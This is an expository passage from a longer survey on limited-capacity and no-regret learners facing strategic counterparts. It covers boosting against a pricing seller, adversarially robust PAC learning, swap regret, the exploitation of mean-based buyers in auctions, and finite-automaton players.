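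### Boosting the three prices

Roth's argument shows that a good mixture exists. Boosting is a way to find one by fitting a single simple rule at a time. Cho and Libgober use AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. Write +1 for "buy" and −1 for "reject". The algorithm starts by giving every price on the record the same weight. In round *k* it finds the rule *h_k* with the smallest weighted error ε_k, and gives that rule a vote of

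$$\alpha_k = \tfrac12 \ln \frac{1-\epsilon_k}{\epsilon_k} .$$

A rule that is right more often gets a larger vote. The algorithm then changes the weights to

$$d_{k+1}(p) = \frac{d_k(p)\, e^{-\alpha_k y(p) h_k(p)}}{Z_k},$$

where *Z_k* is whatever number makes the new weights add up to one. The exponent is negative where the rule was right and positive where it was wrong, so the prices it got wrong gain weight, and the next rule has to deal with them. At the end, the learner buys at price *p* if the sum of α_k *h_k(p)* over all rounds is positive, and rejects if it is negative.

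| Round | Weights on 9.8, 15 and 19.9 | Rule fitted | Error | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | Buy only at 9.8 | 1/3 | 0.347 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | Buy only at 19.9 | 1/4 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | Buy at every price | 1/6 | 0.805 |

(Some rules tie in the first two rounds, and the table shows one way of breaking the ties.) At a price of 9.8, the first and third rules vote to buy and the second votes to reject, so the sum is 0.347 − 0.549 + 0.805 = 0.60 and the learner buys. At 15 the sum is −0.347 − 0.549 + 0.805 = −0.09, and the learner rejects. At 19.9 it is −0.347 + 0.549 + 0.805 = 1.01, and the learner buys. The vote gives the right decision at all three prices, which no single rule does.

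Cho and Libgober start AdaBoost with equal weight on every price, whether rare or common. This matters because a learner that counted its mistakes day by day would mostly ignore the rare price of 15.

Round *k* multiplies an upper bound on the share of wrong answers by √(1 − 4ρ_k²), where the margin ρ_k is the amount by which that round's error falls below one half. If every round has a margin of at least ρ, the vote gets at most a share e^(−2ρ²K) of the prices wrong after *K* rounds. With three prices and a margin of 1/6, this bound drops below one third after 20 rounds. Since one wrong price would already be a share of one third, the vote can make no mistakes from then on, though in the example it needed only three rounds to get every price right.

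Cho and Libgober extend the method from two actions to any finite number, so it also covers an employer choosing among many wage levels. They use a later version of boosting by Indraneel Mukherjee and Schapire, in which the simple rules have to beat a random guesser with a slight advantage.

### Finding the right answers in the record

So far the learner has been given the right action at each price and has only needed a rule that matches them. A real record contains payoffs instead, and a single payoff can mislead. At the price of 6 in the first pricing example, buying was right even though a third of the purchases lost money. For each price, Cho and Libgober's algorithm compares the total that buying would have earned so far with the total from rejecting, and treats the better action as the right answer. It then boosts on these estimated answers.

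The estimates improve quickly if one action is clearly better. At a price of 6, the buyer gains 4 or loses 2, and after the buyer has seen that price a dozen times, the totals indicate the wrong action less than 1 per cent of the time. Cho and Libgober use the theory of large deviations, which describes how fast averages settle, to show that the risk of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially, so the boosted rule also approaches the rational reply exponentially fast.

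The proof requires one action to be strictly better at each price. If the lots at some price are worth exactly that price on average, the totals keep crossing zero and the estimate never settles. A near-tie is almost as bad in practice, because if the seller charged 7.9 for lots worth 8 on average, the learner would need more than 4,000 sightings to reach the accuracy it reached in a dozen at a price of 6.

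Some policies always produce ties, so Cho and Libgober have to show for each application that the counterpart would avoid those policies. In the market with the trap, any price above 10 that a rational buyer might accept also leads to sales at a loss in the high state, so the seller avoids such prices. In their insurance example, a shipping company offers contracts to an insurer that uses the algorithm. The company dislikes risk, so it would rather improve its offer slightly than leave the insurer undecided. In the wage example, ties can remain, but only between neighbouring wage levels, and the outcome is still approximately the rational one.

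The learner must also find out what it would have earned from the action it did not take. Buyers often never learn the value of a lot they reject. Suppose a buyer without this information tries one lot at a price of 6. There is a one-in-three chance that the lot is poor, in which case the buyer's record favors rejecting at that price and the buyer never buys at 6 again. Cho and Libgober mention in a footnote that the algorithm could make occasional trial purchases, but they do not build this into the proof. If the trials became steadily rarer, their average cost would fall to zero in the long run, though each trial at a price of 15 would still cost the buyer 5.

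All this works because the same prices keep coming up, so the noise in the payoffs averages out. Cho and Libgober warn that their approach may fail if a fixed share of the answers stays wrong, and boosting is known to handle such errors poorly. AdaBoost gives more weight to every case it gets wrong, so it keeps adding weight to cases whose recorded answer is mistaken. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates a theorem that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio published in 2010, which covers AdaBoost and other methods that minimise a convex penalty on wrong votes. For any rate of random label errors between zero and one half, such a method ends up with no useful accuracy on some problems that simple rules could solve if the labels were clean. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes several later papers that take the theorem as a warning about convex boosting in general. One possible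 remedy is BrownBoost, an algorithm by Freund that uses a non-convex penalty, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support it.

### Spreading prices to slow the learner

A seller who knows this might avoid repeating prices. Cho and Libgober acknowledge that learning slows as the number of prices in the policy grows, and that a seller who randomises over infinitely many prices can make it arbitrarily slow. The margin in the weak learnability condition shows why. Suppose the seller uses 101 prices, and the right answers alternate between buy and reject from one price to the next. With equal weights, the best one-cut rule gets 50 of the 101 wrong, so its margin is only about 0.005. The formula above then guarantees a perfect vote only after about 94,000 rounds, which take 94,000 periods because Cho and Libgober's algorithm runs one round per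 period.

They reply that the seller's gain would be temporary and would vanish from a long-run average. That is true in their model, but it depends on neither side discounting the future. They note that an earlier version of the paper allowed for discounting and that its main lessons held for sufficiently patient players. The theorem does not cover a seller with a short horizon. It also does not cover a seller who changes policy as the learner learns, a case discussed in the next section.

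Cho and Libgober also propose two ways to limit the number of prices that the learner has to deal with. One is to divide the price range into cells and treat all the prices in a cell as the same price. This stops the seller from slowing the learner down, but it creates a new weakness if other buyers can see exact prices. Suppose the 60 limited buyers use cells half a unit wide, so that 19.6 and 19.9 fall in the same cell. The seller charges 19.9 in the high state. In the low state it charges 9.8 on 98 per cent of days and 19.6 on the rest. Buying in the top cell gains 0.1 on high-state days but loses 9.6 on the rare low-state days, which makes it a bad deal on average. The 60 buyers therefore reject the whole cell, while the 40 abler buyers accept 19.9 and reject 19.6. The seller earns

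$$\tfrac12\,(0.98 \times 980) + \tfrac12\,(40 \times 7.9) = 638.2,$$

which is more than the original trap earned. Cho and Libgober point out that for any fixed policy the algorithm gets closer to the original one as the cells shrink. But a seller who knows the size of the cells can choose its policy to suit them. The cells have to be as fine as the smallest price difference that the seller can use, or keep getting finer as the record grows.

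Their other proposal, smoothing, works more like a grid that becomes finer over time. The algorithm adds a small random amount to each recorded price and shrinks these amounts as data accumulates, which prevents the right answer from changing too abruptly between neighbouring prices. At rare prices, the algorithm falls back on a default action, such as rejecting. A seller has little scope to exploit this, because rare prices can make up only a small share of days. If "rare" means a density below 0.001 per unit of price, and prices span 10 units, that share is at most 1 per cent. Cho and Libgober prove that with smoothing the algorithm comes as close as desired to the rational payoff, provided that the seller's policy is either discrete or has a continuous, bounded density.

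### Robust learning with rules outside the class

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) reached a similar conclusion about a different opponent in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*. They study a learner that gets an honest random sample but later has to classify cases that an adversary has altered. Each case has a known set of permitted alterations, such as small changes to the pixels of an image. The learner's answer counts as correct only if it is correct for every permitted alteration. Like the loan applicant who adds phone contacts, this adversary acts only after the rule is in place.

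A learner is "proper" if it always outputs a rule from its hypothesis class, and "improper" if it may output something else, such as a vote. In ordinary learning, a proper learner can learn any class with a finite VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues prove that this fails when an adversary can alter the cases. They construct a class with a VC dimension of 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even though the class contains a perfect rule. For any proper learner and any sample size, there is a distribution on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting more than an eighth of the cases wrong.

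In the basic construction, the right answer is always "yes". Each rule outputs "yes" everywhere except at a few bad points, which the adversary can reach from some of the cases. No two rules share a bad point. The learner sees unaltered cases, on which all the rules are right, so it cannot reliably identify which rules have bad points near future cases. Whichever single rule it picks, the adversary can move cases onto that rule's bad points. But a majority vote among any three rules is right everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any given point. The vote at the three prices also succeeds because the rules make their mistakes in different places.

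Montasser and colleagues also prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, against any set of permitted alterations. Their learner boosts rules from the class and outputs a majority vote. It can need a lot of data, because the number of cases required grows with the VC dimension *d* multiplied by the dual VC dimension *d\**, which is the VC dimension when rules and cases swap roles. *d\** can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 when *d* is 10.

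Later work has removed the need for this extra data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, show that the 2019 learner was far from the best possible and identify a new dimension that determines which classes are robustly learnable. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, uses bagging, which fits rules to many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. The amount of data this method needs grows only in proportion to *d*. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, use another form of bagging to prove that, in the worst case, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This holds whether or not the class contains a perfect rule.

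These learners are all still improper. In *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) relax the problem by comparing the learner's performance with that of the best rule facing a slightly stronger adversary. They prove that some classes with a VC dimension of 1 still have no proper robust learner. But their own learner is only slightly improper. It fits one rule, then answers each case with the majority of that rule's answers in a small neighbourhood of the case.

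These results support Cho and Libgober's general idea, but they do not extend the theorem to new sellers. The robust learner trains on a sample that the adversary has not tampered with, whereas the seller's policy produces the buyer's whole record. On the other hand, the robust learner is safe against an adversary who has seen the final rule and only wants to cause errors, while Cho and Libgober's seller commits to its policy in advance and wants profit.

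### Is this just more capacity?

A vote among many one-cut rules is a rule with many cut-offs. If the rules have ten different cut-offs, the vote can switch between buying and rejecting up to ten times as the price rises. *Boosting Simple Learners* (Alon, Gonen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general upper bound. If the simple rules have a VC dimension of *v*, votes among *T* of them have a VC dimension of at most the order of *vT* log *T*. A sceptic can therefore say that Cho and Libgober have not shown that a limited learner is safe, because they have given the learner more capacity and moved the limit from the rules it can output to the rules it can fit.

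This is a fair description, and Cho and Libgober likewise describe their learner as restricted in what it can fit to data but otherwise flexible. Combining rules still matters, because if a designer fixes the number of cut-offs, a seller can defeat the algorithm by adding another trap. Boosting sets no number in advance. The algorithm keeps fitting rules until their combined vote can handle the new trap, so nobody has to redesign it.

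It is less clear that boosting itself protects the buyer. To estimate the right answers, the algorithm already has to work out which action has paid better at each price. If the list of prices is finite, a table of those answers would also match the rational reply in the long run. Boosting also saves little computing when price is the only term, because an algorithm can find the best rule with any given number of cut-offs fairly quickly. It saves more when contracts have many terms.

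Boosting has an advantage over a table when most prices are new. da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*, prove that a version of AdaBoost needs an amount of data proportional to the "γ-VC dimension" of the simple rules. This is the largest number of cases whose labels the rules can weakly learn with edge γ (twice the margin ρ), whatever those labels are. For one-cut rules on a line it is about 1/γ, and a pattern of answers that switches *k* times has an edge of roughly 1/*k*. The data needed therefore grows with the number of switches, regardless of how many different prices there are. If a seller spreads its trap over a thousand prices between 12 and 18, a table needs data on each one, but a boosted learner only has to find two switches. The guarantee requires each price to have a single correct answer, which is true of the trap policies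 because each price occurs in only one state.

The same paper shows that judging a boosted learner by the VC dimension of its simple rules can badly underestimate what votes among those rules can do. If a case has *n* features and each rule puts a cut-off on one of them, the VC dimension of the rules grows only like the logarithm of *n*, while the γ-VC dimension grows roughly like the square root of *n*, as long as *n* is below 1/γ².

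A learner can also be limited by how it is allowed to combine its rules. A weighted vote between "buy only at 9.8" and "buy only at 19.9" cannot get all three prices right, because the rules give opposite answers at both good prices and the one with more weight always decides. The instruction "buy if the price satisfies either rule" gets all three right with the same two rules. Alon and colleagues prove more generally that a learner free to choose how it combines simple rules needs on the order of 1/γ of them, up to logarithmic factors, while methods like AdaBoost may need 1/γ². In robust learning, the remaining limit is the number of rules the learner fits. Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner that fits fewer than *d\** rules can fail however much data it has.

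Fitting a single restricted model can sometimes be enough, without any voting. A follow-up paper, *Learning Underspecified Models* (Cho and Libgober, 2022), considers a monopolist who knows only part of its demand curve. The monopolist can save computation by using a wrong model, such as a straight line for a curved demand, and still learn the most profitable decision. However, it faces nature rather than a strategic opponent who could profit from the error.

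The sceptic's point is strongest for Rubinstein's original buyers, who are limited in the rule they can follow each day. A shopper who can manage only one cut-off cannot carry out a vote among three rules, so the theorem does not help that shopper. A computer, however, can easily add up votes. An algorithm that is limited in the rules it can fit is therefore not necessarily exploitable by a seller who commits to one policy, provided that the rules are weakly learnable and the record shows which action would have had the higher payoff.

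## The case that the learning rule is exploited, whatever its capacity

A boosted learner is safe from a seller who sticks to one policy. But a seller can also change its policy as the learner learns, and game theorists have mostly studied this case with learners that aren't limited by capacity. Such a learner has a short list of actions, can take any of them in any round, and afterwards sees the payoff each would have earned. If an opponent can exploit it, the weakness must lie in how the learner uses its record of past payoffs.

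### Regret and swap regret

Suppose that the two players meet for *T* rounds, and that the counterpart knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's algorithm. The learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b_t).$$

Here *a_t* and *b_t* are the actions of the counterpart and the learner in round *t*, and *u_L* is the learner's payoff. The comparison holds the counterpart's actions fixed, even though the counterpart might have acted differently if the learner had. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero as *T* grows, whatever the counterpart does.

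A learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far can do badly against an opponent who can predict its choices. In every round, the opponent may be able to make that action's payoff 0 and the other's 1. The learner then earns nothing, although always playing one of the two actions would have earned at least half of the maximum total. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that the same strategy defeats every deterministic algorithm, so a no-regret learner has to randomise.

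The best-known way to do so is multiplicative weights. In round *t* it plays action *b* with a probability proportional to

$$e^{\eta S_t(b)},$$

where *S_t(b)* is what *b* would have earned so far and η is the learning rate. An action that is slightly ahead is slightly more likely, and one that is far ahead is almost certain. With *k* actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a well-chosen learning rate, the regret per round is at most 2√(ln *k*/*T*). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02.

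Multiplicative weights is a mean-based algorithm, a term introduced in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). If an action's total payoff so far is more than γ*T* behind the best action's, a mean-based algorithm plays it with probability at most γ, where *T* is the number of rounds and γ shrinks to zero as *T* grows. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, including common versions of Exp3, which uses only the payoff of the action it took.

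Swap regret sets a harder test. It asks how much the learner would have gained by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with another:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{swap}}(T) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,u_L(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u_L(a_t, b_t)\,\big].$$

The maximum is over every replacement rule π, such as "play Mid wherever you played Right, and change nothing else". With three actions there are 27 such rules, and only three of them replace every action with the same one. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret by running a separate copy of it for each action.

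### When the counterpart can get no more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues prove that a counterpart can earn close to the Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by repeating one policy. They take the counterpart's best policy and adjust it slightly, so that the reply the counterpart wants becomes the learner's best reply by a clear margin. The learner then loses at least that margin in every round it plays anything else, so a no-regret learner can do so in only a vanishing share of rounds. The adjustment is possible as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that for each action, no other action or mixture does at least as well against everything the counterpart can play.

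They also prove that the counterpart can do no better than the Stackelberg value in three cases. One is a constant-sum game. There, a no-regret learner earns at least as much as the best fixed reply to the counterpart's average play would earn, minus a vanishing amount. The counterpart gets the rest, which is at most the Stackelberg value plus that vanishing amount.

The counterpart can still gain a little over the course of play. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies zero-sum games against a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. In these games, the counterpart's total gain above the value of the game can't exceed the learner's regret, but a counterpart who knows the algorithm can gain an amount of the same order. If it plays safe, it gains an amount of order 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the learner is still finding out which actions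 are bad. If it keeps switching, it gains an amount of order η*T* over *T* rounds, because the learner is always reacting to the previous switch. The learner best balances the two by setting η near 1/√*T*, which leaves the counterpart a total gain of order √*T*. Over a million rounds, that is of order 0.001 a round.

Another case is a learner with no swap regret. If an action, say Left, was not a best reply to the counterpart's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner played it, the learner would have gained by replacing it in those rounds, and that gain would count as swap regret. So in nearly all rounds, a learner without swap regret plays a best reply to the counterpart's average behaviour across the rounds with that action. By definition, the counterpart can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against a best reply.

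The remaining case is a learner with only two actions. In hindsight, it could have played the second action wherever it played the first, the first wherever it played the second, or made both changes. The gain from making both is the sum of their separate gains, and a no-regret learner keeps each of those small. So with two actions, a no-regret learner also has no swap regret.

Similar reasoning explains why the seller who built up trust for a hundred days and then overcharged ended up with exactly 7 a day. At any price, that buyer could only buy or reject. A buyer with no regret at each price can't lose money on average at any of them, so the seller can't collect more than the lots are worth.

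### A game with three actions

With three actions, a counterpart can do better against any mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues use this game to prove it, except that 0.1 replaces a small number that they tie to γ. Each cell gives the counterpart's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

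The counterpart wants to play Bottom against Right, but a rational learner who expects Bottom plays Mid. To make Right a best reply, the counterpart has to play Top at least half the time, and then its average payoff from Right is at most 0. Left always gives it 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Now suppose the counterpart plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that plays the action with the highest total.

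| Rounds | Counterpart plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Counterpart earns | Learner earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

The counterpart averages 0.9 a round instead of 0. Multiplicative weights follows nearly the same path, but it switches gradually when two totals are close, so the counterpart loses a share of rounds that vanishes as *T* grows. The plan works because the first half leaves Mid 500 behind. Mid is the learner's best action in every round of the second half, but it needs all 500 rounds to catch up.

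The learner earns 0 in total, and the best fixed action would also have earned 0, so the learner has no regret. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, do this calculation for mean-based algorithms in general and find that regret per round goes to zero in this setting. They conclude that such algorithms are not necessarily "exploitable" but are more "predictable" than other no-regret learners. The counterpart's 900 is still exploitation as defined earlier, but the learner meets the no-regret standard it was designed to meet.

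The algorithm fails the harder test, having no swap regret, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Mid wherever it played Right. Hartline explains why an algorithm without swap regret would have escaped exploitation. When such an algorithm switches to Right, it starts a separate tally for the rounds in which it plays Right. In those rounds Mid would earn 1 and Right earns 0, so the algorithm soon moves to Mid, and the counterpart starts losing 2 a round.

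But no learner could count on getting that 450. A counterpart who knew that it faced an algorithm without swap regret would go back to a policy that earns it the Stackelberg value instead of trying the plan. The learner would then get between 0 and 0.1 a round, depending on which such policy the counterpart picked. Switching to the safer algorithm takes 0.9 a round from the counterpart and gives the learner at most 0.1.

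### Selling to a buyer that follows its averages

The loss to the learner can be much larger in an auction. Braverman and colleagues consider a buyer who knows what the item is worth to it today, chooses a bid, and only then learns the price. The item is worth 1/4 in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 a round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. (Prices of 1/4, 1/2 and 1 all earn this amount.)

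Suppose that the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, with a separate record for each value, and can bid 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 gets the item free for the first 600 rounds and at a price of 1 for the last 600. When the item is worth 1, the buyer never loses by bidding 1. When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second, so its total gain from bidding 1 stays positive until the end. When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time in the first half and loses 3/4 each time after that, so its total gain reaches zero after another 200 rounds and it switches to bidding 0. In the second half, the seller therefore sells in every round for 200 rounds and in half of the rounds for the last 400, for revenue of 200 + 200 = 400.

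In this version the buyer keeps a surplus of 150, the same as at a fixed price of 1/2. But Braverman and colleagues prove that if the seller offers more bids and carefully times the free and expensive periods for each, it can take almost all of what the items are worth to the buyer, which here is 600. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller does not need to know how much the buyer is likely to value the item. For some distributions, the items' total value to the buyer is many times what any fixed price could earn.

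A seller can extract less from a buyer that refuses to bid above its value. In the example, one scheme against such a buyer earns 350, which is more than 300 but well below 600. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* also describes a full remedy. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer would have done better to copy what it did on days when the item was worth 1/4, because it stopped overpaying earlier on those days. If the algorithm also has no regret relative to acting as if its value were lower, the seller can earn no more than a fixed price would. The proof relies on the similarity between this condition and the one that defines a truthful auction, which is that no bidder gains by misreporting its value.

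Braverman and colleagues argue that the original buyer, which keeps paying 1 for something worth 1/2, seems obviously irrational only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices will last or are a passing anomaly.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result by proving that a seller can take nearly the whole surplus from several mean-based buyers at once. This is harder than with one buyer because the seller also has to get each buyer to reveal its value, so that the item goes to whoever values it most. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* (Aviad Rubinstein and Zhao, 2024) studies a rival bidder instead of a seller. If the learner's value is fixed and publicly known, the rival can't beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner, but in some auctions where the value varies and is private, the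 rival can do much better.

### Learning rules that resist manipulation

Low swap regret is enough to keep an opponent from getting more than the Stackelberg value, and in ordinary games it is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proved that if an algorithm's swap regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, an opponent can exploit it in at least one game.

The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the counterpart earns 1 if the learner plays Left and 0 if it plays Right, while the learner earns slightly more, say 0.01, by playing Right. A rational learner plays Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner that plays Left half of the time has a regret of only 0.005 a round, while the counterpart earns 0.5 a round. A small regret rules out large exploitation only if the learner loses about as much from its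 mistakes as the counterpart gains.

Swap regret is harder to define when the learner has private information, as the auction buyer does. For example, a buyer with two possible values might bid high half of the time at each. This behaviour could be an even mixture of "always bid high" and "never bid high", or of "bid high only when the value is high" and "bid high only when the value is low". Replacing each plan with another can give different results for the two mixtures, so it is unclear how much swap regret the buyer has.

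One answer, polytope swap regret, picks the description most favourable to the learner in each round. Keeping it low is enough to prevent exploitation, and Rubinstein and Zhao prove that it is also necessary if no possible value is vanishingly rare. However, their proof may have to give the counterpart more actions than it had in the game where the learner's regret was high. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, propose profile swap regret, which picks the most favourable description of the whole record instead of each round. They prove that keeping this measure low is necessary and sufficient to prevent exploitation, both in games with private information and in games with several moves in sequence. They also give an efficient algorithm that holds the counterpart's total gain above the Stackelberg value to the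 order of √(*dT*), where *d* measures the size of the game. Profile swap regret can be kept low efficiently even though computing it for a given record is intractable in general.

### How much the counterpart has to know and compute

The plan against the three-action learner can be written in one line, but finding the best plan in a larger game is harder. Deng and colleagues show that it amounts to steering a point through a space whose coordinates are the learner's running totals. Each region of the space corresponds to the action that is ahead there, and each action by the counterpart pushes the point in some direction. They left open how to compute the best route.

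Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no efficient method can find a near-optimal plan against the learner in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. They turn a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every distance is 1 or 2, into a game against multiplicative weights. A near-optimal plan for the game would yield a near-optimal tour, which is known to be hard to find. Any efficient method therefore falls short of the best plan by a fixed amount per round in some games. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* extends this to mean-based learners, under a condition on how fast γ shrinks, and shows that letting the counterpart randomise doesn't help. In zero-sum games, finding a near-optimal plan is easy, because a counterpart that plays its best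 reply to the learner's current mixture comes within the learner's regret of the optimum.

These results offer learners only limited protection. In the hard games, the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and researchers have found efficient plans for auctions, contracts and other structured settings. A counterpart doesn't need the best plan to earn more than the Stackelberg value, as the three-action game shows.

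Lack of knowledge may be a bigger obstacle. A counterpart that does not know the learner's payoffs may need exponentially many rounds in the size of the game to find a policy close to its Stackelberg one. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a counterpart that has advice, such as a simulator that predicts the learner's next move. In a large set of games, a sufficiently accurate simulator reduces the number of rounds from exponential to polynomial. If the counterpart instead has a prediction of the learner's payoffs that may be wrong, it can't in general guarantee itself both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and no regret when it is bad. The auction seller avoids most of this difficulty, since all it needs to know about the buyer's algorithm is that it is mean-based.

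### Several learners at once

With two or more learners, the counterpart can lose even its guaranteed minimum. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, the first paying the counterpart 0 and the second paying it 1. If they start on the first, neither ever has any regret, and they stay there. The counterpart falls short here only if the better outcome counts as its Stackelberg value. A second example uses a more pessimistic benchmark of 0, and the counterpart falls short because the learners cycle through three outcomes that pay it −1/3 on average. D'Andrea proves that the counterpart can still secure a lower benchmark, which assumes that the learners settle on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player would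 gain by always replacing one of its actions with another.

A group of learners can also be easier to manipulate than a single learner. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider a marketplace whose owner faces many sellers' pricing algorithms. Even if each algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its behaviour over time. The algorithms randomise separately, but their actions can still be correlated because they all react to the same history. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that give each seller no swap regret and, when all the sellers use them, prevent the owner from gaining by changing its policy. Each algorithm has to compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in every round, which is thought to be infeasible in large games. They also prove that no efficient set of no-regret algorithms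 could protect the sellers jointly unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute. Protecting a single learner takes little computation, but there is apparently no efficient way to protect a group of learners that can't share private random numbers.

### A learner that gives advice

The counterparts so far have been rational and patient. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) separates the two qualities. The learner is an adviser that sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a decision maker, who chooses an action. The decision maker wants the action to match the number, while the adviser may want it somewhat higher. The adviser uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a running average of the payoff from each message for each number, and favours messages with high averages while still experimenting. In this setting Q-learning is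 equivalent to a version of Exp3, one of the algorithms that the auction seller exploits.

The decision maker knows the adviser's current policy and replies rationally to every message. But it is one of many users, so it does not try to influence what the adviser will learn. In the baseline case, if both sides want the same thing, every stable outcome yields at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication. The rest is lost to experimentation. Because any message might be a random trial, the decision maker reacts cautiously, and the adviser responds by exaggerating.

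If the adviser wants higher actions, its policy never settles. In simulations it typically sends the same message for all numbers above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals the number almost exactly but keeps changing its messages, because for each number it would gain by sending the message for the next one up. The decision maker keeps up with these changes, so the messages stay informative, and both sides earn more than in the best equilibrium between two rational players.

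The decision maker knows as much about its algorithm as the auction seller knows about the buyer's, but unlike the seller, it has no reason to give up payoff today to change what the algorithm does tomorrow. A learner that follows its averages seems to be at risk from patient counterparts, but rationality alone does not make a counterpart dangerous.

### Is this limited capacity under another name?

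The mean-based learner is arguably a limited learner after all. Regret compares it with a class of rules, the fixed actions, much as the PAC guarantee compares a learner with the best rule in its hypothesis class. Both kinds of learner do badly when the counterpart arranges the data so that even the best rule in the class does badly. In the three-action game, the best fixed action earned 0, while replacing Right with Mid would have earned 450. Testing the learner against all 27 replacement rules instead of three fixed actions ends the exploitation. The remedy for the auction buyer also adds comparisons. The usual algorithm without swap regret needs more memory, since it keeps a running total for every pair of actions, nine numbers instead of three.

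Someone who blames the learning rule can answer that being mean-based has nothing to do with memory or computing power. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* lets its learners remember the whole history, including its order, and use it however they like, as long as they rarely play an action whose total payoff is far below the best action's. The plan in the three-action game works against any learner that meets this condition, even one with unlimited memory. A learner that keeps only nine running totals can defeat the plan by using them differently.

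Adding more rules to the comparison does not necessarily help. Suppose a learner matches the best fixed action over every long stretch of rounds, not just the whole game. It would switch to Mid in the second half and escape this particular plan. But if its swap regret still grew in proportion to *T* in some other game, a counterpart could exploit it in some game. The order-1 perceptron similarly had an infinite VC dimension but could not match the one pattern that mattered. Defining "capacity" as the size of a class of rules therefore explains neither case well. Defining it as having the right rules for a particular counterpart covers both, but then "limited capacity" means little more than that the learner has a weakness.

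The two weaknesses also differ in who can exploit them. A seller who never changes policy can exploit a buyer with one cut-off, but earns only the Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner. A counterpart can exploit a mean-based learner only by changing its behaviour over time. Boosting removes only the first weakness. At each price, Cho and Libgober's algorithm treats the action with the highest total payoff so far as the right one, which is how a mean-based learner chooses. This does no harm in the first pricing example, where the buyer can only buy or reject. With three actions, a counterpart that could switch from Top to Bottom halfway through would exploit the algorithm, however many simple rules the algorithm combined.

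## The case that limits can be harmless or protective

The exploited players described so far kept adjusting to what their counterpart did. The one-cut buyer chose its best rule for the seller's policy, and the mean-based learner followed its running totals. A counterpart cannot steer a player that follows a fixed rule, and if it knows the rule is fixed, it has to adjust to that player instead.

### Forcing the stronger player to adapt

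Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, study a repeated game between a player with unlimited abilities and one who can use only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's action, and the opponent's action helps determine the next state. The machine must also be able to get from any state to any other.

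Gilboa and Samet show that the unlimited player then has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every such machine. Roughly, the player experiments until they have worked out the machine and then plays the best reply. The limited player can rely on the stronger player to do this, and in some games can use that to "blackmail" them.

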